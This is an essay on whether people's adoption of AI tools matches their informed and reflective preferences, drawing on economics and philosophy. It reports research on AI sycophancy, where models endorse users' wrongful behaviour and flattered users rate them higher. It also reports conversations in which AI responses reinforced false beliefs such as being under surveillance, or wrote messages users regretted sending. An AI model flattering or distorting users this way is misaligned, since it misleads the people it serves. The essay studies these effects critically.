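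These bounds can fail if some people react against defaults. Suppose 40% of users always choose agreeable, 30% always choose candid, 15% follow the default and 15% do the opposite. Whichever setting is the default, 55% end up with agreeable, so the default seems to have no effect. Yet if everyone in the last two groups prefers candid, 60% of users do.

Goldin and Reck's method cannot detect a misunderstanding that people carry from one frame to the next. Users who mistake the agreeable assistant's praise for an honest assessment may choose that assistant under both defaults, and the method would count them as preferring it. Trying more defaults would not reveal the error.

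## What would people choose if they knew the facts?

Researchers can detect a misunderstanding of this kind by correcting it and seeing whether people choose differently. If a user takes the agreeable assistant's praise for an honest assessment, they could show her how often it praises bad plans, then let her choose again. Her informed preference is the assistant she would choose knowing this. It depends on which facts she has, so she may prefer one assistant after seeing their records on business plans and the other after seeing their records on medical questions.

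The effect of the missing facts can be measured in money:

bias = willingness to pay before information − willingness to pay after it

Suppose a writing tool costs $20 a month. A user values it at $30 a month, but she would value it at $15 if she knew how many of its suggestions she would later undo. The $15 difference is her bias. She buys the tool expecting to gain $10 a month, but she loses $5.

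The size of the loss depends on the price as well as the bias. If the tool cost $10, she would still overvalue it by $15, but she would buy it even if she knew the facts, and would come out $5 ahead. If it cost $35, she wouldn't buy it at all. Her mistake costs her money only when the price is between $15 and $30. A bias can also be negative. Someone who values the tool at $10, but would value it at $25 if he knew the facts, misses a $5 gain by not buying it for $20.

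Mistakes in opposite directions can cancel out in adoption figures. Suppose 70 of 100 users adopt the agreeable assistant. When all 100 learn the facts, 15 adopters drop it and 15 non-adopters take it up. The total is still 70, so the gap between adoption and endorsement is zero by informed preference, even though 30 people would have chosen differently had they known the facts.

### Giving people the facts at random

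The most direct way to measure bias is to inform a random half of a group and compare their choices with those of the rest. Allcott and Taubinsky (2015), in *Evaluating Behaviorally Motivated Policy*, did something close to this with light bulbs to test whether Americans kept buying incandescent bulbs because they overlooked the cost of the electricity. Compact fluorescent bulbs use about a quarter of the electricity and last about eight times as long.

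The experiment gave each of its 1,533 participants $10 to spend. Most began by choosing between one fluorescent bulb and a pack of four incandescents at 15 different pairs of prices. The point at which a person switched showed how much more she would pay for one than for the other. A randomly chosen group then read that eight years of light would cost $56 with incandescents and $16 with a fluorescent, including electricity, and answered a question that checked their understanding. A control group read about national bulb sales instead. Everyone then chose between the bulbs at the same 15 pairs of prices. The researchers picked one of each person's choices at random and carried it out, so participants had a reason to take every choice seriously.

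The information raised average willingness to pay for the fluorescent bulb by $2.30 relative to the control group. By the formula above, the average bias was minus $2.30, because people had undervalued the bulb. (Allcott and Taubinsky define bias with the opposite sign.) When the two packs cost the same, the information raised the share choosing the fluorescent by 12 percentage points, to about 77%.

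The other 23% knew about the $40 saving and still wanted incandescents, and many of them would have paid substantially more to get them. Allcott and Taubinsky therefore conclude that ignorance and inattention could justify a subsidy of about $3 for fluorescent bulbs but not a ban on incandescents. The experimenters told participants about the saving but let each of them decide how much it mattered. On average it mattered far less than $40, the amount by which someone looking only at running costs might have said people undervalued the fluorescent.

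Sales figures would have given a misleading estimate of the bias. Among people who were close to indifferent between the two packs, the information raised the value they placed on the fluorescent pack by an average of $2.11, but it changed purchases only as much as a 94-cent price cut would have. This can happen when the people who are most mistaken are also far from switching. Counting how many users cancel an AI subscription after a warning could mislead in the same way. Collecting bids for each assistant before and after the warning would be better.

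This method assumes that the information corrects people's beliefs and attention without affecting their choices in any other way. Allcott and Taubinsky call this perhaps the greatest weakness of their approach, since participants might, for example, choose the fluorescent to please the experimenters. To check, they also told some participants that it contains mercury and warms up slowly. Those participants had less reason to think that the researchers favoured it, but the effect on their choices was statistically indistinguishable from the effect on the others. In a real shop, similar information had no statistically significant effect on sales, and the researchers could rule out an increase of much more than 5 points. So the $2.30 may overstate the mistakes that shoppers make in practice.

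### Learning from people who already know

Researchers can also compare ordinary buyers with experts. In *Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?* (2015), the economists Bronnenberg, Dubé, Gentzkow and Shapiro studied American households' purchases of headache remedies. Shops often sell their own version of these with the same active ingredient as the national brand. The average consumer chose the national brand 26% of the time, compared with 9% for pharmacists. Chefs likewise bought fewer branded staples, such as salt and sugar, than similar people who weren't chefs.

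If pharmacists differ from other shoppers only in what they know, ignorance explains the 17-point difference. That assumption is fairly plausible for headache pills, because most people want the same thing from them, but less plausible for chatbots. Programmers tend to know more about how language models work than other people do, but they also use them for different tasks and may have an employer who pays. A programmer who avoids the agreeable assistant may know something about flattery that other users don't, or may just dislike chatty software.

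The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has proposed a broader version of this approach. He suggests looking at what people choose when they are informed, have to choose actively instead of accepting a default, pay attention to everything relevant, and are free of biases such as unrealistic optimism. Their choices, rather than the planner's tastes, would then guide policy for everyone else. For example, an employer could show some staff the test results for both assistants, ask each person to pick one with no default, and give new staff the more popular one.

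The new staff may want something different. The economists Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman doubt that outsiders can know what unbiased choosers would want, because people's circumstances vary so much. Sunstein himself treats informed choices as a strong presumption that can be overridden, because he thinks even informed people sometimes choose what makes their lives worse.

### Do programmers know whether AI saves them time?

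AI coding tools are a good test of whether adopters understand what they are adopting, because programmers use them every day and can time their own work. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran a randomised trial for METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. They recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, averaging about two hours each. The researchers randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, most developers used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

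Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would cut the time they needed by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut their time by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). So for a task that would take an hour without AI, developers thought they needed about 48 minutes with it but needed about 71.

The developers misjudged what AI contributed, but their forecasts of how long each task would take were fairly well correlated with the actual times, both with and without AI. Screen recordings showed that, with AI, they spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them, which may be why they missed the slowdown.

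Outside experts did even worse. Economists predicted that AI would cut the time by 39%, and machine learning researchers predicted 38%, although both groups were offered money for accurate forecasts. Knowing a lot about AI in general did not help them predict its effect on these tasks, which is a reason to be cautious about treating AI experts like the pharmacists.

The trial found that developers held a false belief, but it didn't measure bias as defined above, because nobody asked them what they would pay for the tools before and after learning the result. Suppose a developer values her time at $60 an hour and cares only about speed. On a one-hour task, she thinks AI saves her $12 when it actually costs her about $11, so her bias is about $23. But if she also finds working with AI less tiring and would pay $15 for that, she gains about $4 despite the slowdown, and she might well keep using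 it after learning the result. Some developers in the trial did say that AI made the work less effortful, and most kept using Cursor. Becker and colleagues could not tell how much of the slowdown came from developers trading speed for ease.

They also warn against generalising from these results. The developers knew their large, mature projects very well, which left less for AI to add, and they accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. The same tools might have saved time for someone starting a small project or working on unfamiliar code.

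### How long does a correction last?

In February 2026, METR (2026) reported a follow-up study with newer tools that could do more of a task by themselves. The study began in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. When AI was allowed, tasks took the returning developers 18% less time (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include a small slowdown.

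The true gains were probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take him two hours with AI and 20 hours without. Another completed none of the tasks for which AI was not allowed. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put some people off. Developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

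Turning down $50 an hour to work without AI is strong evidence that a developer wants to use it. It is weaker evidence that AI saves time, since the earlier developers were confident that it did and were wrong. These refusals also make it harder to measure whether AI saves time, because the people who gain the most from it, or think they do, drop out of the comparison. As more people adopt a tool, it may become harder to find out what they would do without it.

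These studies show that a correction can go out of date. A developer who read the first result in July 2025 and gave up her coding tools would have been better informed than most of her colleagues. If she were still avoiding them a year later because "AI slows developers down", she would probably be mistaken. Any description of an informed preference therefore needs to state the date and product version as well as the facts, and so does any selection claim based on it. The first trial was some evidence that a tool could spread among experienced developers while slowing them down, but it is poor evidence about the tools they use now.

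This problem may also affect a survey of 349 technical workers that METR (2026) ran between February and April 2026. The workers' median estimate was that AI made their work between 1.4 and 2 times as valuable, depending on how the question was worded. METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of any group. They knew about the earlier mistake, so their estimates may be more accurate than everyone else's. METR leans weakly towards that explanation, but it also suggests that they may have put too much weight on the old finding, or that they do different work. Comparing their estimates with other workers' cannot settle which explanation is right.

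Other results from the survey also give reason to be cautious about what users report. METR looked closely at seven people who had reported at least tenfold gains on two or more questions. It could check the public output of two of them, and concluded that both were overstating their gains. The median respondent also said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI for a month, but METR considers this weak evidence, partly because employers get most of the benefit from an employee's extra output.

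More recent evidence points to large gains from newer models, though it doesn't repeat the original comparison. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), published on 30 November, reports a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster. They were randomly assigned either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Giving everyone the same task prevents people from holding back the tasks for which they most want AI. But nobody worked without AI, so the pilot can inform a choice between the two models but not whether to use AI at all.

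### Faster at what?

Even a correct figure for speed may not be what a user needs to know. METR distinguishes gains on the tasks people did before they had AI, gains on the tasks they do now, and gains in the value of their work. Suppose a researcher uses AI to build an interactive chart of her data in one hour, when it would have taken her ten. That is a tenfold speed-up, but she wouldn't have made the chart without AI. If it is as useful to her as two hours of her ordinary work, she has gained one hour, not nine. In the survey, the median reported gain in speed was threefold, higher than any of the median gains in value.

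An employer may need to know different facts than its employees do. Chen and Stratton's *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026) studied 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools made coding more productive, but the firms' software output did not rise to match. With AI agents, one reason was that colleagues still had to review the code. Reviews took longer, and a larger share of the changes needed revision. A developer could therefore be right that AI speeds up her coding even though her manager correctly sees that the team isn't delivering much more.

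Sometimes the adopter has facts that nobody else can check. Between August and October 2026, METR spent 11 weeks examining how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. A rival deciding whether to copy Anthropic's use of AI would not have that evidence.

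### Which facts count, and who picks them?

What people would choose can depend on which facts they are given. For example, Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, gave high-school students in Turkey access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. Students with an ordinary chat version scored 48% better on the practice problems than students without AI. On a later exam without AI, they scored 17% worse than students who had never had access to it. A second version, designed to give hints instead of answers, raised practice scores by 127% and largely avoided the harm in the exam.

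A student with accurate information would have good reason to want the ordinary chatbot if they heard only about the practice scores, and to avoid it if they heard only about the exam. Students were unlikely to discover the problem themselves, since those who had used the ordinary chatbot didn't think they had learned less.

A notice telling students that "AI lowers exam scores" would also mislead them, because the version of the tool that gave hints largely avoided the harm. A student needs to know the result for a tool like the one she uses, and even that result is an average that may not apply to her.

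Suppose that 70 students in 100 use an ordinary chatbot to practise. The invented numbers below show how the share who would still choose it might depend on what they learn.

| What students learn | Would choose the chatbot | Gap between adoption and endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| It raises practice scores | 75 | −5 points |
| It lowers exam scores | 40 | 30 points |
| Both | 50 | 20 points |

All three gaps are correct measures of informed preference. A critic who reports only the 30 points largely decides the answer by choosing what to tell people, even though the critic hasn't overruled anyone's choice. A company that advertises only the practice scores does the same in the other direction.

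Researchers can't tell people everything, because nobody could list or absorb every relevant fact, and a standard that required this would amount to idealised preference. They can limit their own influence by publishing the list of facts before they see how people respond, and by including facts that count against their own view, as Allcott and Taubinsky did by mentioning the mercury.

Researchers can also let people choose which evidence they receive. Before anyone sees a result, each student could say whether she cares more about finishing tonight's homework or passing the exam in June, and then get the evidence on that. This works less well for effects that people don't know to ask about. Few students would think to ask whether a chatbot makes them overconfident, so someone else has to raise that question and explain why it is relevant.

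## What do people endorse after thinking it over?

Suppose a user has seen how often the agreeable assistant praises bad plans. Late one night she opens it anyway, because she wants to hear that her plan is good. The next morning she wishes she had asked the candid one. Her preference for the agreeable assistant was informed, but she doesn't endorse it on reflection.

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt introduced the usual terms for such cases in 1971. A first-order desire is a desire to have or do something, such as to hear praise. A second-order desire is about one's own desires, such as the wish not to want praise so much. Frankfurt compared two drug addicts. One hates his craving and wishes it didn't move him to act. The other is glad of his craving and would try to revive it if it faded. Both take the drug, so a record of what they took wouldn't distinguish them. Adoption figures likewise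 don't distinguish a user who is happy that she likes praise from one who wishes she could do without it.

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein use a test much like reflective endorsement in their 2008 book *Nudge*, where they recommend steering people only in ways that leave them better off "as judged by themselves". Their test makes the chooser the judge, but it doesn't specify when she should judge or what she should know by then.

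It is also unclear why her second-order desires should override her other desires. The philosopher Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a desire about a desire is just one more desire. The user could in turn disapprove of her morning self for being too strict. Frankfurt thought this series ends when a person commits herself decisively to one of her desires. That may be what happens, but a researcher still needs a way to find out which desire she has committed herself to.

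### Letting people correct themselves

One way to find out what people endorse after thinking it over is to show them that a choice they made conflicts with a principle they accept, and let them decide which to give up. Suppose someone picks a 20% chance of $10 over a 40% chance of $6 and a 20% chance of $7. When the 20% chance of $7 is removed, she switches to the 40% chance of $6. Many people would agree that removing an option she didn't want should not have changed her choice.

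Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tested whether people regard such conflicts as mistakes. They showed 110 people, mostly undergraduates, six principles of this kind. For each one, participants decided whether to have it determine their choices between lotteries or to choose for themselves, with real money at stake. On average, about 85% accepted each principle. Only about 10% accepted reversed versions, such as "if you prefer A to B and B to C, choose C over A", so participants weren't just agreeing with whatever they were shown.

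Participants then chose between lotteries in 33 problems, many of which earlier researchers had used to show people breaking these rules. Participants broke rules they had accepted 30% of the time and rules they had not accepted 24% of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Finally, the experimenters showed each participant the rules she had accepted side by side with the choices that broke them. She could change her choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything alone. People changed their choices to fit the rule in 47% of these conflicts and dropped the rule in 13%. In 37% they changed nothing, perhaps because they thought the rule was right in general but not here, or because they didn't much care.

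People might revise their choices just because someone asks them to. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, tested this with 596 Cornell students, who made hypothetical choices about investing for retirement. The researchers asked the students to reconsider pairs of choices that were already consistent as well as inconsistent ones. The 237 students who returned for a second session a few weeks later revised 46% of their inconsistent choices but only 1.9% of the consistent ones. By the end, they made 8.4% of the possible inconsistencies, down from 22.4%.

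The one exception was the principle that, roughly, people should ignore what they might have won if things had gone differently. Students kept breaking it. They seem to have cared about regret, even after they saw the conflict.

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, looked for more cases like this. They used lotteries such as these two, in which one random draw determines what each would pay:

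| Chance | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First lottery | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Second lottery | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries offer a 20% chance of €30. The first has a 42% chance of €9 and the second only 38%, so by the standard theory everyone should take the first. But in the last column, someone who took the first gets nothing and sees that the second would have paid €30. A person who dreads that outcome might take the second lottery and stand by the choice after thinking it over.

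Herweg and colleagues also let participants revisit all their choices, and they left out the reversed rules because absurd alternatives may make the ordinary rules look better. Of the violations they could clearly classify, about 70% were intentional and 30% were mistakes.

So one team found that people mostly correct themselves, and another found that they mostly don't. The lotteries probably explain part of the difference, since Herweg and colleagues chose ones that gave people a reason to break the rules. If so, whoever designs the questions has a lot of influence over how many "mistakes" people admit to.

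The same method could work for AI. A researcher might ask a user whether she accepts the rule "I want to hear about serious flaws in my plans". If she does, he could show her two times she gave a higher rating to an answer that left out a serious flaw. She could then change the ratings, drop the rule or keep both. To avoid biasing her against the agreeable assistant, he should also mention a reason for dropping the rule, such as that people sometimes just want encouragement.

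### Paying to be stopped

The user who opens the agreeable assistant at eleven might be willing to pay for a lock on it. She wouldn't need a lock if she expected to follow her own plans, so paying for one would suggest that she disapproves in advance of what she will later choose.

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) studied whether people endorse how much they use their phones. In 2020, about 2,000 American adults installed an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. A random group could also set daily limits for each app. The limits took effect the next day, and in most cases users couldn't immediately override them. Nobody paid participants to set limits, yet 78% set limits low enough to restrict their use and were still using them in the last weeks of the experiment. Over 12 weeks, the group with access to limits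 used the six apps for 22 minutes a day (16%) less than the control group. On average, participants would give up $4.20 to have the limits for three weeks.

The 22 minutes may understate the problem, because using an app today makes people want it more tomorrow. Allcott and colleagues estimated this effect by paying another random group to cut back for three weeks. Three to six weeks after the payments stopped, that group was still using the apps 12 minutes a day less than the control group. With habits included, their model implies that people would use the apps 48 minutes (31%) less per day if they had no self-control problems.

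Everyone in the experiment had adopted a smartphone, and most said it made their lives better, but they disapproved of some of the time they spent on it. The gap between adoption and endorsement was therefore in minutes of use rather than number of users. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) estimates that overuse costs American social media users about $20 billion a year, while individual platforms are worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year to them. People may likewise value chatbots highly, as the surveys of willingness to accept suggest, and still use them more than they would like.

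Participants also vary widely around the average. Self-control problems account for less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of them and more than 100 minutes for 13%. Saying that people in general are hooked would be wrong about the first group and would understate the problem for the second.

To learn which kind of assistant people endorse, which limits on time don't reveal, a company could sell a lock that keeps an assistant in candid mode for a week. If a user who could otherwise switch modes freely would pay $3 for the lock, she presumably wants candour now and doubts that she will choose it later.

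If she later stops buying the lock, the right conclusion is less clear. *SwitchTube* (2026) describes research on HabitLab, a tool for cutting down on distracting websites and apps. Its users tended to start with demanding restrictions and move to easier ones, while still hoping to return to the demanding ones. They may have failed to keep to a standard they still endorsed, or learned that it was unrealistic.

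Some people restrict their own use of AI. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) quotes someone who turned a favourite AI character into "a kind of accountability partner" that made it easier to step away. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) describes people who quit after noticing that chatbots were harming their mental health. Both papers draw on online posts, so they can't show how common this is.

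### Do people like being flattered?

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, compared how often AI models and people endorse what someone has done or plans to do. The 11 models, which included GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, did so 49% more often on average, which appears to mean 49 percentage points. On general requests for advice, people endorsed the action 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48 points higher. The researchers also used 2,000 Reddit posts in which people asked whether they had behaved badly in a dispute and readers decided that they had. The models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

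These models are now old, and Anthropic reports that sycophancy has declined from one generation to the next. People's responses to flattery have probably changed less. Cheng and colleagues studied these responses in three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States.

In the first two experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dispute in which Reddit readers had blamed them, then read a reply that either took their side or didn't. In the third, 800 participants described a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it over eight turns with a model set up either to affirm the participant's behavior or to disapprove of it.

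| Effect of flattery | Imagined disputes | Real conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling "in the right" | up 62% and 43% | up 25% |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | down 28% and 21% | down 10% |

Participants nevertheless rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. They also trusted the flattering model more and were more inclined to use it again, by about 13% in the live chats. Some described it as "objective", "fair" or "honest". People rated a reply lower when told it came from an AI and not a person, but it influenced their judgement just as much.

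This is good evidence that a flattering assistant should gain users, other things being equal, because people rate flattering answers higher and say they will come back. The evidence that they don't *want* flattery is weaker. Participants rated the model just after using it, and each saw only one kind, so nobody compared the two or had time to reconsider.

If the participant was at fault, being less willing to apologise is certainly bad for the other person in the dispute, but that doesn't settle whether it is bad by the participant's own standards. In the live chats, no outsider had heard both sides, so some of the people who didn't want to apologise may have had nothing to apologise for. The comparison was also with a model that disapproved of what participants did, and that model may have made some of them too contrite. The researchers had no neutral model to compare with, partly because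 people often read neutral replies as approval.

A follow-up could test reflective endorsement directly. A week after participants talked to the model, researchers could tell them it had been told to take their side, show them what the other model would have said and ask which they would rather have talked to. Researchers could count an answer like "I thought it was being honest" against the flattering model and one like "I knew, and I needed it that week" in its favour.

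### What regret reveals and what it misses

People sometimes disown a choice unprompted. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for this in conversations with Anthropic's Claude. They consider a person disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs about it are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't true to her own values, or her actions don't fit those values. In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might convince her that the forest is scrubland, pressure her into ranking economic needs above the forest even though she cares about it, or write a public comment for her that misstates her view.

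A transcript rarely shows a user's values, so the researchers mainly measured whether a conversation had the potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Claude Opus 4.5 graded 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. Severe potential was rare. It appeared in about 1 conversation in 1,300 for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. But about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some distortion. Users generally asked for the responses they got, with questions such as "am I wrong?" and "what should I say?"

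Separately, Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users rated thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025.

| What the conversation contained | Approval |
|---|---|
| Potential to distort beliefs, values or actions | Above average |
| Signs that the user had adopted false beliefs | Above average |
| Signs that the user had made value judgements that weren't her own | Below average |
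| Signs that the user had acted against her own values, for example by sending a message the AI wrote | Below average |

Some users who had sent the AI's messages to partners or relatives came back upset, writing that "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their own intuition. Users who had adopted false beliefs, such as that the police or intelligence agencies were watching them, were more likely to thank the AI for opening their eyes. Some had ended relationships or sent confrontational messages because of these beliefs, and most still held them.

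The lower approval in the table's last two rows may partly reflect how the researchers identified those conversations. They acknowledge that they often relied on the user's expressions of regret, and people who say they regret something are likely to give it a thumbs down. A user who sent an AI-written message and was delighted with the result would not appear in those rows. The table therefore doesn't establish that people like handing decisions to an AI until they act on its advice. The high approval among people with false beliefs is more informative, because the researchers didn't use regret to identify them.

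The raters may not be typical users either, and each rating applies to a whole conversation. The study also doesn't capture regret that people never mention to the AI. For example, someone whose marriage suffers because of a chatbot's advice may not go back and tell it.

Regret can therefore reveal some harms, but it misses any that the user never notices. Let h be the share of users whom an assistant has led into something they would disapprove of if they knew the facts. Let d be the share of those users who notice, and f the share of everyone else who feel regret anyway, perhaps because a sensible decision turned out badly. If everyone who notices feels regret, then

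share who feel regret = h × d + (1 − h) × f.

Suppose one assistant misleads 40% of its users and half of them notice, while another misleads 60% and only a tenth of them notice. If misled users feel regret only when they notice, and 10% of the users who weren't misled feel regret anyway (f = 10%), then 26% of the first assistant's users feel regret but only 10% of the second's do. A developer who kept the assistant with less regret would keep the second, which misleads more of its users.

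One remedy is to correct people's false beliefs before asking what they endorse, which combines this standard with informed preference. That should work for someone who has overestimated a business plan, but it may not work in the most serious cases that Sharma and colleagues describe. Those users had come to treat everything that happened as further proof of a conspiracy, and they might see the correction the same way.

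High approval of disempowering answers also doesn't automatically lead developers to build AI that gives more of them. Developers often train a preference model, a program that predicts which answers people will rate highly, and then reward the AI for answers that score well. Sharma and colleagues tested one with 360 artificial conversations in which users invited the AI to confirm a belief or make a decision for them. For each conversation, they generated 32 answers and picked the highest-scoring one. The winning answers were about as likely to be disempowering as answers in general, so the preference model didn't select for or against the trait.

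The potential for distortion became more common in the rated conversations over the year. Selection could explain the increase, but so could several other changes. For example, users may have become more comfortable discussing personal problems with AI, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

### Can second thoughts be wrong?

Suppose a user lets an AI write a message to her former partner. He takes it badly, and she regrets sending it. If he had replied warmly, she might have been pleased with the same message. Her regret would then reflect his reply more than her decision to use the AI. Even the best available choice can lead to regret. Someone who takes the first of the two lotteries above has the better odds, but one time in five she will find that hers paid nothing while the other would have paid €30.

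Researchers can reduce the influence of hindsight by asking people for their views before they know the outcome, or by asking about a general policy, such as letting an AI write all messages of a certain kind. They can also follow Bernheim's advice and give regret more weight when it reveals a false belief.

Later judgements aren't always better. Benjamin and colleagues think reconsidered choices are most trustworthy when people are deliberating about something abstract. They point out that people may change a good plan for the worse as a temptation gets closer.

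People may also say what makes them look good. Wanting honest criticism sounds more admirable than wanting praise, and survey respondents can say they want it without giving anything up. Putting money at stake helps, but may not be enough. Allcott and colleagues cite work by Carrera and others showing that people sometimes sign up for commitment contracts to please the experimenter or by mistake. They reply that their own participants kept their limits for 12 weeks, and that those who used the limits tended to report more problems with self-control. That is a fairly convincing answer for phone apps, but a single survey question about flattery would not have such support.

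An outsider's checklist can't replace the user's own judgement. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) found that young adults' views of whether they depended on chatbots didn't match their scores on existing measures of AI dependence. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) cites critics who argue that intensive use of ChatGPT shouldn't count as a disorder without clear evidence of impaired control, distress or harm. If someone uses an assistant for six hours a day and is content with that after thinking about it, their use meets the standard of reflective endorsement, even if a checklist would class them as dependent.

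A user who decides, after reflection, to let an AI make decisions for her is not necessarily disempowered. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, most people preferred to have a rule they agreed with choose for them, and nobody would call them disempowered. Patients also defer to doctors for good reasons. Sharma and colleagues accept that deference is not in itself disempowering, and suggest that the high ratings for such conversations could reflect "a robust human desire to defer".

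But the researchers also hold that each person has to discover her values for herself, and they count handing moral judgements to an AI as a potential distortion. Someone who has always taken moral questions to a priest, and now takes some of them to Claude, might not share that ideal. If the researchers count her deference against the AI even though she approves of deferring, they are applying their own values in place of hers.

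A transcript alone can't show whether a user chose to rely on an AI after thinking it over or drifted into it. Two people might both ask an AI to write every message they send. One finds writing painful and has decided to spend her effort elsewhere, while the other started with one difficult email and never stopped. To tell them apart, researchers could have the arrangement lapse every month unless the user renews it, and show the user a sample of what the AI wrote in their name before they decide. Users might approve of the arrangement as a whole and still dislike some of the messages. If they asked the AI whether to renew, its answer could shape the values they were using to judge it.

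## What would a perfectly informed and rational version of a person want?

Some philosophers try to exclude the effects of a person's moods, mistakes and outside influences by asking what she would want if she were fully informed and rational, which they call her idealised preference. If this approach works, it could show that a user doesn't really want the agreeable assistant even though she chose it, knew its record and has no regrets.

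### Facts, logic and imagination

In his 1979 book *A Theory of the Good and the Right*, the philosopher Richard Brandt counted a desire as rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person repeatedly and vividly confronts the desire with the relevant facts, without anyone telling her what to value. A user who craves praise might picture, each time she opens the agreeable assistant, the plans it praised that later failed. Her craving is irrational if it would fade and rational if it would persist, however unattractive other people find it. Brandt's ideal person has only the facts available at the time, so whether a desire counts as rational can change as people learn more.

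The economist Harsanyi, in *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, distinguished a person's manifest preferences from her true ones. Her manifest preferences are those shown in her behaviour, and they may rest on false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong emotion. Her true preferences are those she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in the best state of mind for choosing. Harsanyi thought this distinction let him call some wants irrational while still judging what is good for each person only by her own preferences.

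Harsanyi's later paper, *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, applies the idea to drug addiction. If an addict decides after careful thought that he would be better off without the drug, and seeks medical help, that is his informed preference even if he keeps giving in. The same is true if he decides the opposite after equally careful thought. Harsanyi mentions that Freud refused strong painkillers during his last illness because he would rather think in torment than be unable to think clearly. But Harsanyi sets aside "spurious" preferences, such as a neurotic person's compulsion to wash his hands. Someone has to decide which preferences are compulsive, and people could easily disagree about a user who talks to a chatbot all evening.

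The philosopher David Lewis held that values are what we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. In *Dispositional theories of value* (2009, first published in 1989), he lists "What conditions are 'ideal'?" among the questions this raises. His answer stresses imagination and, according to Sobel's *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009), requires the ideal person to imagine each option accurately but not to know every fact.

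*On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith, 2021) illustrates the difference between knowing a fact and vividly imagining it. Denny knows that giving $10,000 to a malaria charity would probably save several lives, but he is inclined to buy a grand piano. If he vividly imagined what saving those lives means, he would want to give the money away. Similarly, a user may know how often the agreeable assistant praises bad plans but not have imagined telling her staff that the business has failed. She may not have imagined months of blunt criticism either, and vividly imagining only one of these could sway her choice.

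### Why ask the ideal self for advice?

A woman who knew everything would already know whether her business plan was good, so she would have no use for either assistant. It doesn't follow that her actual self should do without one. Overlooking how idealising someone changes what they need is an example of the conditional fallacy. *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) explains that the philosopher Peter Railton designed his account to avoid it.

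Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, calls the actual person A and the ideal version A+. A+ has complete knowledge of herself and her surroundings, has unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and makes no mistakes in choosing means to her ends. What is good for A is what A+ would want A to want, or to seek, if A+ were in A's position. A+ wants no more information for herself, but she may well want A to look for more.

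Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and homesick and craves a glass of milk. He doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, the perfectly informed and rational version of Lonnie, knows this. He also knows how distasteful Lonnie would find clear liquids, but on balance would want him to drink them. Tad, another traveller in the same state, does want clear liquids, so he drinks them and perks up while Lonnie stays listless.

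An adviser of this kind takes the person's weaknesses into account. If a user gives up whenever someone criticises her, her ideal self might recommend the agreeable assistant, at least for first drafts. So a critic can't assume that an ideal adviser would always recommend a candid assistant, even if the critic is sure that a perfectly rational person would want one for herself.

Railton also holds that ordinary facts about Lonnie's body, tastes and circumstances make clear liquids good for him. Lonnie-Plus's opinion only reflects those facts. This works well for dehydration because doctors can study it without asking what Lonnie-Plus would want. It is much harder to say which facts about a user would determine how much praise is good for her.

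### What would humanity want?

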